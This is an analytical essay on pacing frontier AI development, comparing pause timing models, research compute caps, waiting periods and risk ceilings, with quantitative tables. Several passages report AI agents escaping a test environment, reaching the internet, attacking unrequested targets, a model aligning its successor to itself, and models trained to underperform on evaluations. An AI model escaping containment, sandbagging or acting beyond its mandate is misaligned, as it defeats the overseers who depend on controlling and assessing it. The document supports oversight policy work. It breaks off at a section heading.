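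If a regulator aims for the middle of this range, and the error in its estimate of the developer's position has a standard deviation of three months, as in the earlier margin calculation, the pause starts inside the range only about 30 percent of the time. Missing the range on either side breaks the promise, so the promise alone is no reason to prefer an early error to a late one.

Complying with the ceiling also means accepting a higher total risk. The best start that complies, month 13.5, cuts the chance of catastrophe by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 47.9 without the ceiling. An immediate pause would cut it by more than 43.2 points but would break the ceiling later. A regulator who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe at any point on the curve would do better to limit the total hazard.

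The permitted start dates depend on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.30 a month, the pause can start anywhere from month 8.5 to month 16.7, which includes the best date overall. With a ceiling of 0.0492, the one used in Gan's main scenario, no 12-month pause of this kind complies. In the main scenario, where knowledge keeps its value, a year of safety work at the start can meet that ceiling, but only if the developer also puts its spare computing power into safety afterwards.

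### Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause

Bostrom reaches a different answer with a model that divides time into phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any further delay before its developers deploy it at scale. Safety work reduces the chance that deployment causes a catastrophe, at a rate that changes from phase to phase:

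chance of catastrophe at launch = p₀ × exp(−(r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …))

Here p₀ is the chance if launch were immediate, t is the number of years spent in each phase, and r is the rate at which risk falls during that phase.

Bostrom expects moderate safety progress in Phase 1, then a jump, or "safety windfall", once researchers can study the real system. The windfall would come partly from looking for failures while slowly raising the system's capability, and from building oversight into the actual model. He expects researchers to solve the easiest problems first, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts, each with slower gains than the last.

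The next table uses invented rates to show how this produces a short pause. The risk is 50 percent when the system first becomes available.

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at the end | Average fall per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very rapid progress | 3 months | 80% | 33% | 5.5 points |
| Fast progress | 12 months | 50% | 17% | 1.4 points |
| Slower progress | 3 years | 10% | 12% | 0.1 points |

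In Bostrom's model, waiting does harm because people alive today go on dying of causes that a successful AI might cure. With the death rates in his simplest version, the developer in this example should launch after 15 months, when progress slows. Across many of his own settings, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

If the developer can also speed up Phase 1, doing so is often best, because the more productive months then come sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

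He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven levels from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing the test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results, without setting a date in advance. This resembles an open-ended pause, but it works only if decision-makers are willing to act on a failed test.

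### Holding a finished system

Bostrom's argument depends on how dangerous it is to hold an undeployed system. In his main model, the catastrophe risk comes at launch, so the developer can study the finished system for a year without running that risk. In Gan's model, the developer runs a risk every month it operates an AI system, and that risk is highest at the end of the curve.

Bostrom considers whether near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous before launch, for example by helping people make biological weapons. When he doubles the ordinary death rate to one in 20 per year to account for this, the best pause becomes somewhat shorter. Gan's hazard of standing still at the top of the curve is about 0.6 a month, more than 140 times that doubled rate.

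Gan's condition shows how quickly research would have to reduce risk to justify holding a finished system. Suppose launching the system carries a 50 percent risk, which is a hazard of 0.69. At Gan's level of danger, holding it for a month is worthwhile only if research during that month removes at least 58 percent of the risk ahead. Gan's main scenario assumes 8.3 percent a month, and the fastest phase in the table above removes about 13 percent.

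Bostrom could still be right despite these figures, because an undeployed system might be far safer to hold than Gan assumes. If its hazard were 0.01 a month, research would need to remove only about 1.4 percent of the later risk each month to justify waiting. But the hazard of an undeployed system is not zero, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. A developer that plans to follow Bostrom's advice should first show that it can contain the system it wants to study.

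### When nobody knows the arrival date

A plan to pause once a system exists also requires someone to recognise the moment and be ready to act. Late on Gan's curve, a short delay greatly increases the risk. With constant productivity, starting a pause two months late raises the risk from 23 to 28 percent if the planned date is month 9. If the planned date is month 15, the same delay raises it from 50 to 81 percent, which is higher than the risk without a pause.

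Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive may imply little time to prepare. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) estimates that, without a slowdown, AI will greatly speed up AI research during 2027 and superintelligence will arrive around early 2028. The estimate relies partly on research automation at Anthropic, as assessed by METR, an independent evaluator. Jurkovic concludes that avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months, unless the leading company solves alignment during the takeoff.

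The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose pacing today with little setup time, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A commenter on the project's blog disputes this, arguing that nobody has used the existing laws to slow a technology and that writing a new federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months. Companies could then sue, and a single judge could suspend the rule while the case continues.

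An unsigned comment is weak evidence about the law, but a delay that long would be enough to defeat a plan to wait. Suppose the dangerous system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years and the rule takes 18 months to write. The rule then comes too late in 38 percent of cases if officials start now, and in 63 percent if they wait a year before starting.

Jurkovic therefore recommends that campaigners focus on voluntary action by the companies or on California's government, and turn to Congress or the president mainly after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But a plan that depends on such an incident would start late.

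Preparing early doesn't commit anyone to pausing early. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the world lacks the tools to pace development deliberately, and one signer calls for building them "before we need them". Even someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI has reason to want a way to stop training, auditors and legal powers in place beforehand.

### Before the Automated Coder

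In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, where Gan's curve starts. Some members thought starting immediately would clearly do good on average, while others thought the effect would be neutral or weakly positive. They disagreed partly because they had different forecasts for when the Automated Coder will arrive. If it is very near, starting now is almost the same policy as starting at the milestone.

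Starting early puts more of the delay before the Automated Coder and less after it, which is a reason to wait if most of the danger comes during the takeoff, as it does in Gan's scenario. Early pacing may also use up some of the American lead over China, leaving less time for a slowdown later.

Slowing down could instead leave the US with a larger lead over China when the most dangerous models exist. American companies' security can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so if they build very capable models at full speed, China might steal them almost immediately. A slower pace gives the companies time to improve security first. This works only if security improves faster than Chinese developers catch up on their own.

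The AI Futures Project also argues that acting early sets a precedent and gives officials experience. For this reason, everyone on the team supported an immediate trial of moderate pacing, including those who saw little direct benefit in aggressive pacing. They thought the trial that would do the most direct good was requiring companies to devote 5 to 20 percent of their computing power to safety research.

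By December, the group was calling for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that the US was serious about negotiating. Lifland doesn't think developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the safety research.

Gan gives the developer a fixed 12 months of delay and asks where on the curve to use them, but Lifland expects an early pause to help secure an international agreement that could provide many more years. If it does, saving the 12 months for the best point on the curve would be a mistake.

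If the talks failed, the US would have used up part of its lead, but the time might not be wasted, depending on what companies did with it. In Gan's main scenario, a six-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 37 percent even if no agreement follows. A pause before the Automated Coder would probably help less, because more of the findings could be out of date by the time they were needed.

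### Plans that may not be carried out

Someone who decides to wait is relying on other people to stop later. The AI Futures Project warns that the government might change its mind, or that agreement on the milestone might come too late. Companies will also have more to lose from stopping as their models become more valuable.

In the case most favourable to waiting, an immediate pause cuts the risk by 44.8 points and a pause at month 9.2 cuts it by 47.9. Waiting is therefore better only if the later pause has more than a 94 percent chance of happening. In the slower, 36-month takeoff, the threshold is 88 percent. Few political promises to make a sacrifice later are that reliable, so under Gan's assumptions, doubts about follow-through are enough to outweigh the gain from better timing.

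A government that pauses early may fail to resume. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, decision-makers may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are young and healthy enough to do so safely. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but worries more about delay under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide powers over timing.

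Katja Grace considers this danger small. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters expect, people are unlikely to forget about it. Grace also thinks stopping dangerous AI too little would do far more harm than stopping it too much.

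*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) gives a more specific reason why development might not restart. It argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would end. Markets would lose confidence, and further progress in AI would come only from the slow improvement of chips.

An early pause could cause investment to collapse, but the loss would mainly be delayed benefits. Capability would also rise more slowly and less overhang would build up, giving safety researchers more time. OpenAI resumed work after its pauses in 2026, but those lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence of how investors would respond to a year-long pause.

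### Practice and false alarms

An early restriction can make a later pause more or less likely. The AI Futures Project expects officials and companies to learn from it, but a pause that seems pointless could discredit the next one. Bostrom warns that even unheeded calls for a pause can do similar damage, because if no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who made them.

On Gan's figures for a pause at month 9.2, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of carrying it out lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 4.8 points. A trial that raises that chance from 60 to 70 percent is therefore valuable even if it barely slows development. A trial that lowers it to 50 percent would have to reduce the risk directly by about 4.8 points to offset the risk it adds.

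The design of the restriction affects which outcome is more likely. Bostrom fears poorly designed rules that produce paperwork without reducing the danger, exemptions that move development into the military, and bans that drive it to less careful developers or countries. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead by pausing, since this needs no new regulator and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause can last only the few months by which any company is ahead.

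In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating AI by about four. Lifland also values the chance to practise the technique.

A government can limit the damage from a false alarm by saying in advance what an early restriction is for. If it justifies the restriction by predicting a disaster within months, people will think it was wrong when a year passes without one. It could instead announce the restriction as a trial to find out whether auditors can track how companies use their computing power. People could then judge the result even if no dangerous model appeared.

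## Choosing what to restrict

A government that announces a trial restriction has to say what companies must do less of, and supporters of pacing have mostly not said what that would be. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and expects policymakers to choose a flawed mechanism if nobody works out a good one first.

The right limit depends on the danger. Limits on *deployment* restrict how customers use AI, so they suit harms that customers cause or suffer, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. Limits on *development* restrict how a company builds its next model, so they suit dangers inside the company, such as a model escaping or sabotaging research, or a spy copying it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test, which limits on deployment would not have prevented.

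The AI Futures Project uses "deployment lag" for a rule about when a company may use its own new models for research. The term can mislead because the rule limits development, so "waiting period" is clearer.

### Taxing or limiting deployment

The simplest deployment limit is a flat tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Calero rejects it in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* because it would tax a weak model that helps an office worker at the same rate as a strong one that replaces her. Calero would instead raise the rate with the model's capability, assuming that stronger systems replace more people. A flat tax would be right if job losses depended on the amount of AI use instead, and no tax would be needed if AI replaced few workers.

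The government would therefore need good labour statistics and a way to rank models by capability. Computing power per query is only a rough guide to capability, and the other measures have flaws too. Companies could escape the tax by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the government couldn't set the rate very high.

None of this adds much time at any particular capability level. Lower sales leave less money for research, but that effect is indirect and hard to control. A ban on new data centres would have a stronger effect, but it would restrict both deployment and development. It would also restrict specialised systems such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which bring scientific benefits at little risk.

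### Capping the computing power for research

An *R&D compute cap* limits how much computing power a company may use to improve its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the most detailed version. In its example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research and 19 percent for serving customers. After the change, research falls to 19 percent, serving customers rises to 51 percent, and safety work and classifiers that detect misuse also get a larger share.

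Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, by a year. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. Cutting the research share from 64 to 15 percent at the Automated Coder milestone therefore roughly halves the speed and delays top-expert-dominating AI by about nine months.

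A percentage cap loosens as the company buys more chips. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests, as one option, fixing research computing at a tenth of its end-of-2026 total. On Gan's curve, holding research to 10 percent of the computing the company owns at the time delays the top of the scale by about ten months, while holding it to 10 percent of what the company owned at month 0 delays the top by more than four years, far longer than the lead allows. A regulator could aim for a delay between the two by letting a fixed cap grow at a chosen rate.

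Like Gan's compute floors, a constant percentage adds most of its time early in the takeoff. The AI Futures Project considers this a defect because it thinks extra time is worth more later.

To enforce a cap, somebody has to know what the chips are being used for. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job with its owner, chip type, chip-hours and data, and classify it as capability work or something else. Work that improves capability counts against the cap even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 other projects drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they used. An outside auditor would check the figures.

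A company could get around this by using outside computers, labelling capability work as something else, or training on material generated while serving customers. Calero adds that it could split into several companies, each with its own allowance. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that reports 15 percent might be using 21 percent, and the nine-month delay on Gan's curve would shrink to just under seven months.

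Some algorithmic progress would continue even under a perfectly enforced cap on computing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing developers needed to create 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which suggests that a cap would eventually restrict innovations of this kind. Barnett nevertheless doubts that caps alone would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers can still test ideas that need little computing, and companies can adopt what others publish.

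### A cap or a tax

Calero would add a progressive tax on research computing just below the cap, with a threshold high enough to spare small companies. A cap controls the amount of computing directly, so it suits harms that arrive suddenly once capability passes some point. A tax suits harms that grow smoothly, such as economic disruption, and lets companies continue the research they value most.

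Under a tax, the government knows roughly what the policy will cost the industry but not how much research will continue, while under a cap it knows the amount of research but has to guess the cost. The tax also weakens with time, because companies will pay more for research as it becomes more productive. That relieves some overhang, but it leaves the tax weakest when research is most dangerous. For catastrophic risk, governments should therefore rely mainly on the cap, which fits Koh and Sanguanmoo's finding in favour of adaptive limits.

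Calero considers tradable permits, like those in carbon markets, but likes them less. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but a unit of computing does more at a frontier company than at a startup.

### Reserving shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's August proposal would achieve a similar result by setting minimums for other uses of computing power. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause, because companies would have to leave any computing power they didn't sell idle.

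The true figure for capability research would be higher than 5 percent, because safety research often leads to ways to make models more capable. In its forecasts, the group assumes that this spillover adds another 5 percent, for an effective total of 10 percent.

Much research is both safety and capability work, so an auditor would struggle to tell the two apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from the computing reserved for safety research. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor. The project would reserve only about 5 percent at first, so little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability work, and would raise the share once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

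Publication might discourage a company from running safety experiments on its best models, for fear of leaking how they work, which would make the research less relevant. Exceptions for sensitive code would help but would create more work for the auditors. Any published capability findings would also reach China, which would shrink the lead. The group considers a private alternative, in which auditors judge whether the work counts as safety research and estimate how much capability the company gained from it.

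A safety share doesn't have to slow development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the extra computing for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In his baseline, doing so early in the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

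This makes a safety share attractive even to people who oppose slowing down. Gan's comparison limits how much service customers may lose, so slowing could add more than the one point of protection in that comparison if a rule accepted larger losses.

### Limiting the size of training runs

A *training-run cap* limits the computing power used in any one run. It is easier to enforce than a cap on all research, because one huge training run is hard to disguise as thousands of customer requests. It adds time at the capability level the largest permitted run can reach, and that level gradually rises as algorithms improve.

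Calero estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of a company's research computing, though the figure comes mainly from one company in one year. A cap on these runs would not directly restrict the other nine tenths, where most algorithmic progress happens. It would slow some of that progress indirectly, since certain methods work only at large scale. Training models to reason, for example, would have achieved little with a model as small as GPT-2.

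Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that training a model to reason adds more capability per unit of compute than other work after pretraining. Companies can also use compute on methods that a training cap may miss, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A finished model can do more with a coding environment or web access. Calero would therefore use the training cap only as a backstop, to stop a company from putting its whole research allowance into one enormous run.

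*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a more hopeful view of computing limits in general. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so a regulator worried about such an explosion shouldn't rely on the result.

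### How a waiting period works

During a *waiting period*, researchers keep using the best older model. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a waiting period of nine months. Under a *freeze*, which is stricter, companies may never use models above a set capability level for AI research.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out the daily procedure. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version it wants to use, and until the clock runs out its staff may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some failures take longer to show, such as those of agent swarms or of models working on long tasks. An auditor could release a named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

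Training could continue during the wait. If the rule also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and overhang would build up.

Enforcement depends on recognising when an AI is doing AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this by examining the AI's activity. An exception for safety research would make their job harder, for the same reason that a safety share is hard to police.

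A company could also claim that its new model is no better than the last one, or train it to do badly on the tests. In annawang's version, a developer would face a penalty if its claim proved wrong, and the rule would cover a whole family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last one that had completed the waiting period. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably expose deliberate underperformance by training the model further on research tasks and searching the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

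The delay from a waiting period comes later than the delay from a cap. The next table applies a two-month wait to Gan's curve, assuming that the company can use the Automated Coder itself from month 0. The last column shows a cap that cuts research from the usual 50 percent of computing power to 32 percent, which delays the top of the scale by as much as the wait does.

| Capability | Date at full speed | Delay from a two-month wait | Delay from a 32 percent cap |
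| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.21 | Month 10 | 0.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.35 | Month 13 | 1.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.60 | Month 16 | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 1 | Month 18 | 2.6 months | 2.6 months |

Early on, a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the company loses little by waiting. At the end of the full-speed curve, a two-month-old model does research at only 40 percent of the newest one's pace. Slower research also delays the better models that would have sped it up, so the total delay can exceed the wait.

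People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development have less reason to object to a waiting period, because if they are right, the wait will hardly slow anything. A waiting period also encourages companies to release a model to the public before using it for research, which gives outsiders more warning.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with no worse aims but greater capabilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

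In the same essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have learned much about dangerous agents from the models of the time. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors. Some forms of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

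By November the argument had turned to legislation. Amodei still opposed a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block public releases and internal training or use.

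It would also include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Amodei is targeting what the essay calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for smaller parts of model development for years, and the waiting period is meant to draw a line somewhere between the two.

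Anthropic took several steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, and would extend the delay if necessary. It adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment for every model that "advances the frontier". It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This last step limits deployment but does not slow research inside the company.

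Amodei hopes other companies will copy such steps, which the essay calls a race to the top. Job candidates who choose Anthropic for one of its practices tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could lead other companies to adopt a 14-day wait, but it seems less likely to make them accept a delay long enough to lose their place in the market.

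### What the delays amount to

A rule's nominal delay is how long it makes a company wait, while its effective delay is how much later a dangerous capability arrives. All the estimates below come from members of the AI Futures Project or from its models.

| Restriction | Milestone | Effective delay | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 percent research cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
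| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
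| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

The six-week delay causes a net delay of only a few days because only one training run stops. Staff can still run experiments, improve algorithms and prepare data, so the run starts later but from a better position. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Even if the net delay were a week, the 14-day wait would slow AI more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff.

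The six weeks still have value. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it can use all six weeks for security work whatever happens to the research. The delay may therefore do more to make that one model safer than to slow AI.

The waiting periods work the opposite way, because each one delays the next improvement and the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the total delay is still modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures look similar to Lifland's, but they used the same group's model, so the agreement is little evidence that the model is right.

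Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major new models, a company could keep making small upgrades to the AI its researchers use and lose much less time.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals wouldn't provide it. A longer wait would help, but on Gan's curve, even permanently barring the company from using anything better than the Automated Coder would delay the top of the scale by only about 12 months, because the company's computing power would keep growing. A two-year delay would require limiting computing power as well.

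The AI Futures Project's reply welcomed the waiting period and asked for a longer one. Lifland also supported the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The deeper disagreement is over how long safety work will take, which Lifland estimates at many years.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it, even though Anthropic's strategy of leading the race depends on the claim. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The dispute is over whether the same kind of care will be enough for much more capable ones, and a few months' delay is a reasonable plan only if it will.

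### The dispute over assessed risk

The rules so far restrict things a regulator can count, such as chips or days, while a limit on *assessed risk* restricts the danger directly. In the AI Futures Project's August version, several outside groups with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for the coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below a ceiling such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

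The group called a risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. It adds time when assessors see the most danger, usually late in the takeoff. It also rewards safety measures other than slowing down. If a company caught its model trying to align the next model to itself, a compute cap would not require the company to respond, while a risk ceiling would push it to withdraw the model until it had a fix. Companies would also have a reason to choose AI designs whose reasoning people can follow, even if those designs cost more to run.

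The regulator has to observe a probability that nobody can measure directly. Companies could evade the limit by persuading the assessors, or by satisfying them on near-term risk while neglecting longer-term safety research. The August proposal already acknowledged this and warned that a hostile government could use vague risk judgments to punish a company it disliked. It is also unclear whether a company can keep to a ceiling without overrunning its lead.

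In November, the same group published Westover's case against using such a system now. Under what Westover calls safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape control, and must halt development if they aren't convinced. Westover compares this to driving at full speed towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected.

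Blocking risky deployments also does not address danger that exists before deployment. Thieves could steal the methods for building a model that its developer has judged too dangerous to use. If a bad test result can block a model, companies also have less reason to test it on tasks where it might misbehave.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of catastrophe is safe. The arguments would be complicated and the commercial pressure strong, so auditors would probably approve dangerous models, and companies would then continue as before with official approval.

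The two positions are closer than they look, because the August proposal put assessed risk last in its sequence, after simpler rules had allowed time to train the assessors. The proposal also covered everything a company does, so Westover's complaint about looking only at deployments applies less to it than to the narrower version. Westover's complaint that risk assessment is immature applies to both versions, and an incident in September 2026 supports it. OpenAI's agent reached the live internet, although the company's safety case assumed that it couldn't.

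Westover wants to develop a science of risk assessment and use simpler rules until it exists. Besides the fixed compute cap, these rules could include a six-month waiting period and a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research. Stopping now would also help negotiations, since a company that has already given something up is easier to believe than one that promises to stop once things become dangerous.

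Simple rules also have flaws. A compute cap restricts careful and reckless companies alike, and it keeps slowing development after the danger has passed. Westover accepts that a regulator needs risk assessments to find the right pace. Lifland also thinks that, although its judgments will be contested, the government should be able to block dangerous models because companies can't fairly weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

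At first, a regulator could apply the cap and the waiting period by default and let assessors tighten them or order a model withdrawn, but not relax them. An overconfident assessment could then fail to add protection, but it couldn't weaken the default rules. Assessors could gain the power to relax the rules later, after auditors had compared the assessors' past estimates with how the models behaved. This would postpone Calero's plan to give companies more research computing in return for an approved safety case, because that plan depends on reliable assessments.

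Caps and waiting periods also work well together. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued for restricting companies' internal use of new models rather than moving computing power away from research. Two members of the AI Futures Project replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that using both would be best if politically possible. The cap slows research at once, and the waiting period has more effect later. They consider the two policies close enough in value that advocates should push for whichever is clearly easier to pass.

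## Working out what the protection costs

Anyone who proposes a cap or a waiting period also has to say what would be lost. Customers lose services when a company moves computing power to safety research or takes longer to improve its models. Everyone waits longer for the benefits of advanced AI, including medical treatments that could save lives. A country that slows down also gives up some of its lead.

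These losses are measured in different units: a share of services, a number of deaths and a number of months. To add them up and weigh the total against a lower chance of catastrophe, people have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be. People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether a policy is worthwhile, and a single figure for "net benefit" would hide why. Gan reports lost services and remaining risk side by side and doesn't convert one into the other.

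### Keeping a ceiling and a deadline together

Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a risk ceiling, and also that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. To test whether the regulator can keep both promises, Gan compares the safety knowledge that the ceiling requires with the most that researchers could produce in time.

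The final model sets the requirement because it is the most dangerous. Operating it without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling in the main scenario is 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. Researchers therefore have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, or halve it about 5.8 times.

How long this takes depends on safety productivity. At the value Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving would take 2.9 months if the company gave safety research all its computing power, and the final model would be safe enough after 17.2 months.

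The time available is 30 months: 18 for development at full speed, plus the 12 months of permitted delay. So the test is

17.2 / a ≤ 30

where a is the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted value. If a is below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises. Pausing earlier, slowing down more smoothly or doing the research in a different order doesn't help, because none of these makes researchers learn faster than the maximum already assumed.

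A regulator who fails the test has to relax one of the promises. At half the fitted productivity, the research takes at least 34.4 months, so the regulator would have to extend the deadline to allow 16.4 months of delay instead of 12, or keep the deadline and raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. A shorter lead also makes the test harder to pass. If the country could delay by only six months, productivity would have to be at least 0.72 of the fitted value.

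Passing the test doesn't guarantee success, because the test assumes that safety research gets all the computing power for the whole 30 months, which would leave none for building the models.

### Safety research first, then the usual path

To find a policy that works, Gan has the company start with safety research alone and hold capability at the Automated Coder level. The company later follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, but its extra computing power lets it devote a smaller share to capability research.

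In the most cautious version, the first phase lasts 12 months and safety research then gets everything that capability research doesn't need. This version keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, Gan has neither found a rule that works nor shown that none exists.

A regulator who can rule out productivity below the fitted value can choose a cheaper version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research and then leaves some computing power for customers. The next table compares the two versions when productivity equals the fitted value.

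| | Cheaper version | Most cautious version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research alone | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| Later shares for capability, safety and customers | 21, 40 and 39 percent | 12.5, 87.5 and 0 percent |
| Services lost over two years | 52 percent | 100 percent |
| Services lost over five years | 4.1 percent | 13 percent |
| Delay to each capability level | 7.5 months | 12 months |
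| Chance of catastrophe | 8 percent | 2 percent |

The value of services in these figures depends on the quality of the models and the amount of computing power used to serve customers. Gan assumes that quality rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, and that doubling either quality or computing power raises the value of services by about 41 percent.

The two-year losses look so much worse than the five-year losses because services grow quickly. At full speed, the first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total, so a company that provides no services for the first 30 months can still deliver 87 percent of the five-year value. That won't reassure a company with debts to pay next year. It also depends on the company surviving 30 months without customers while still buying chips at the usual rate, which seems unlikely without public money.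 The version with smaller losses has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the company provides no services for 7.5 months.

If takeoff is slower, the cautious version gives up far more. When full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the cautious version gives up 43 percent of five-year services, because customers get nothing for 48 of the 60 months. The other version gives up 6.1 percent.

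Both versions also assume that early research will keep protecting later models. If half of the knowledge from that research no longer applies by the end of the curve, even the cautious version needs productivity about 7 percent above the fitted value to stay under the ceiling.

### The price of the last six points

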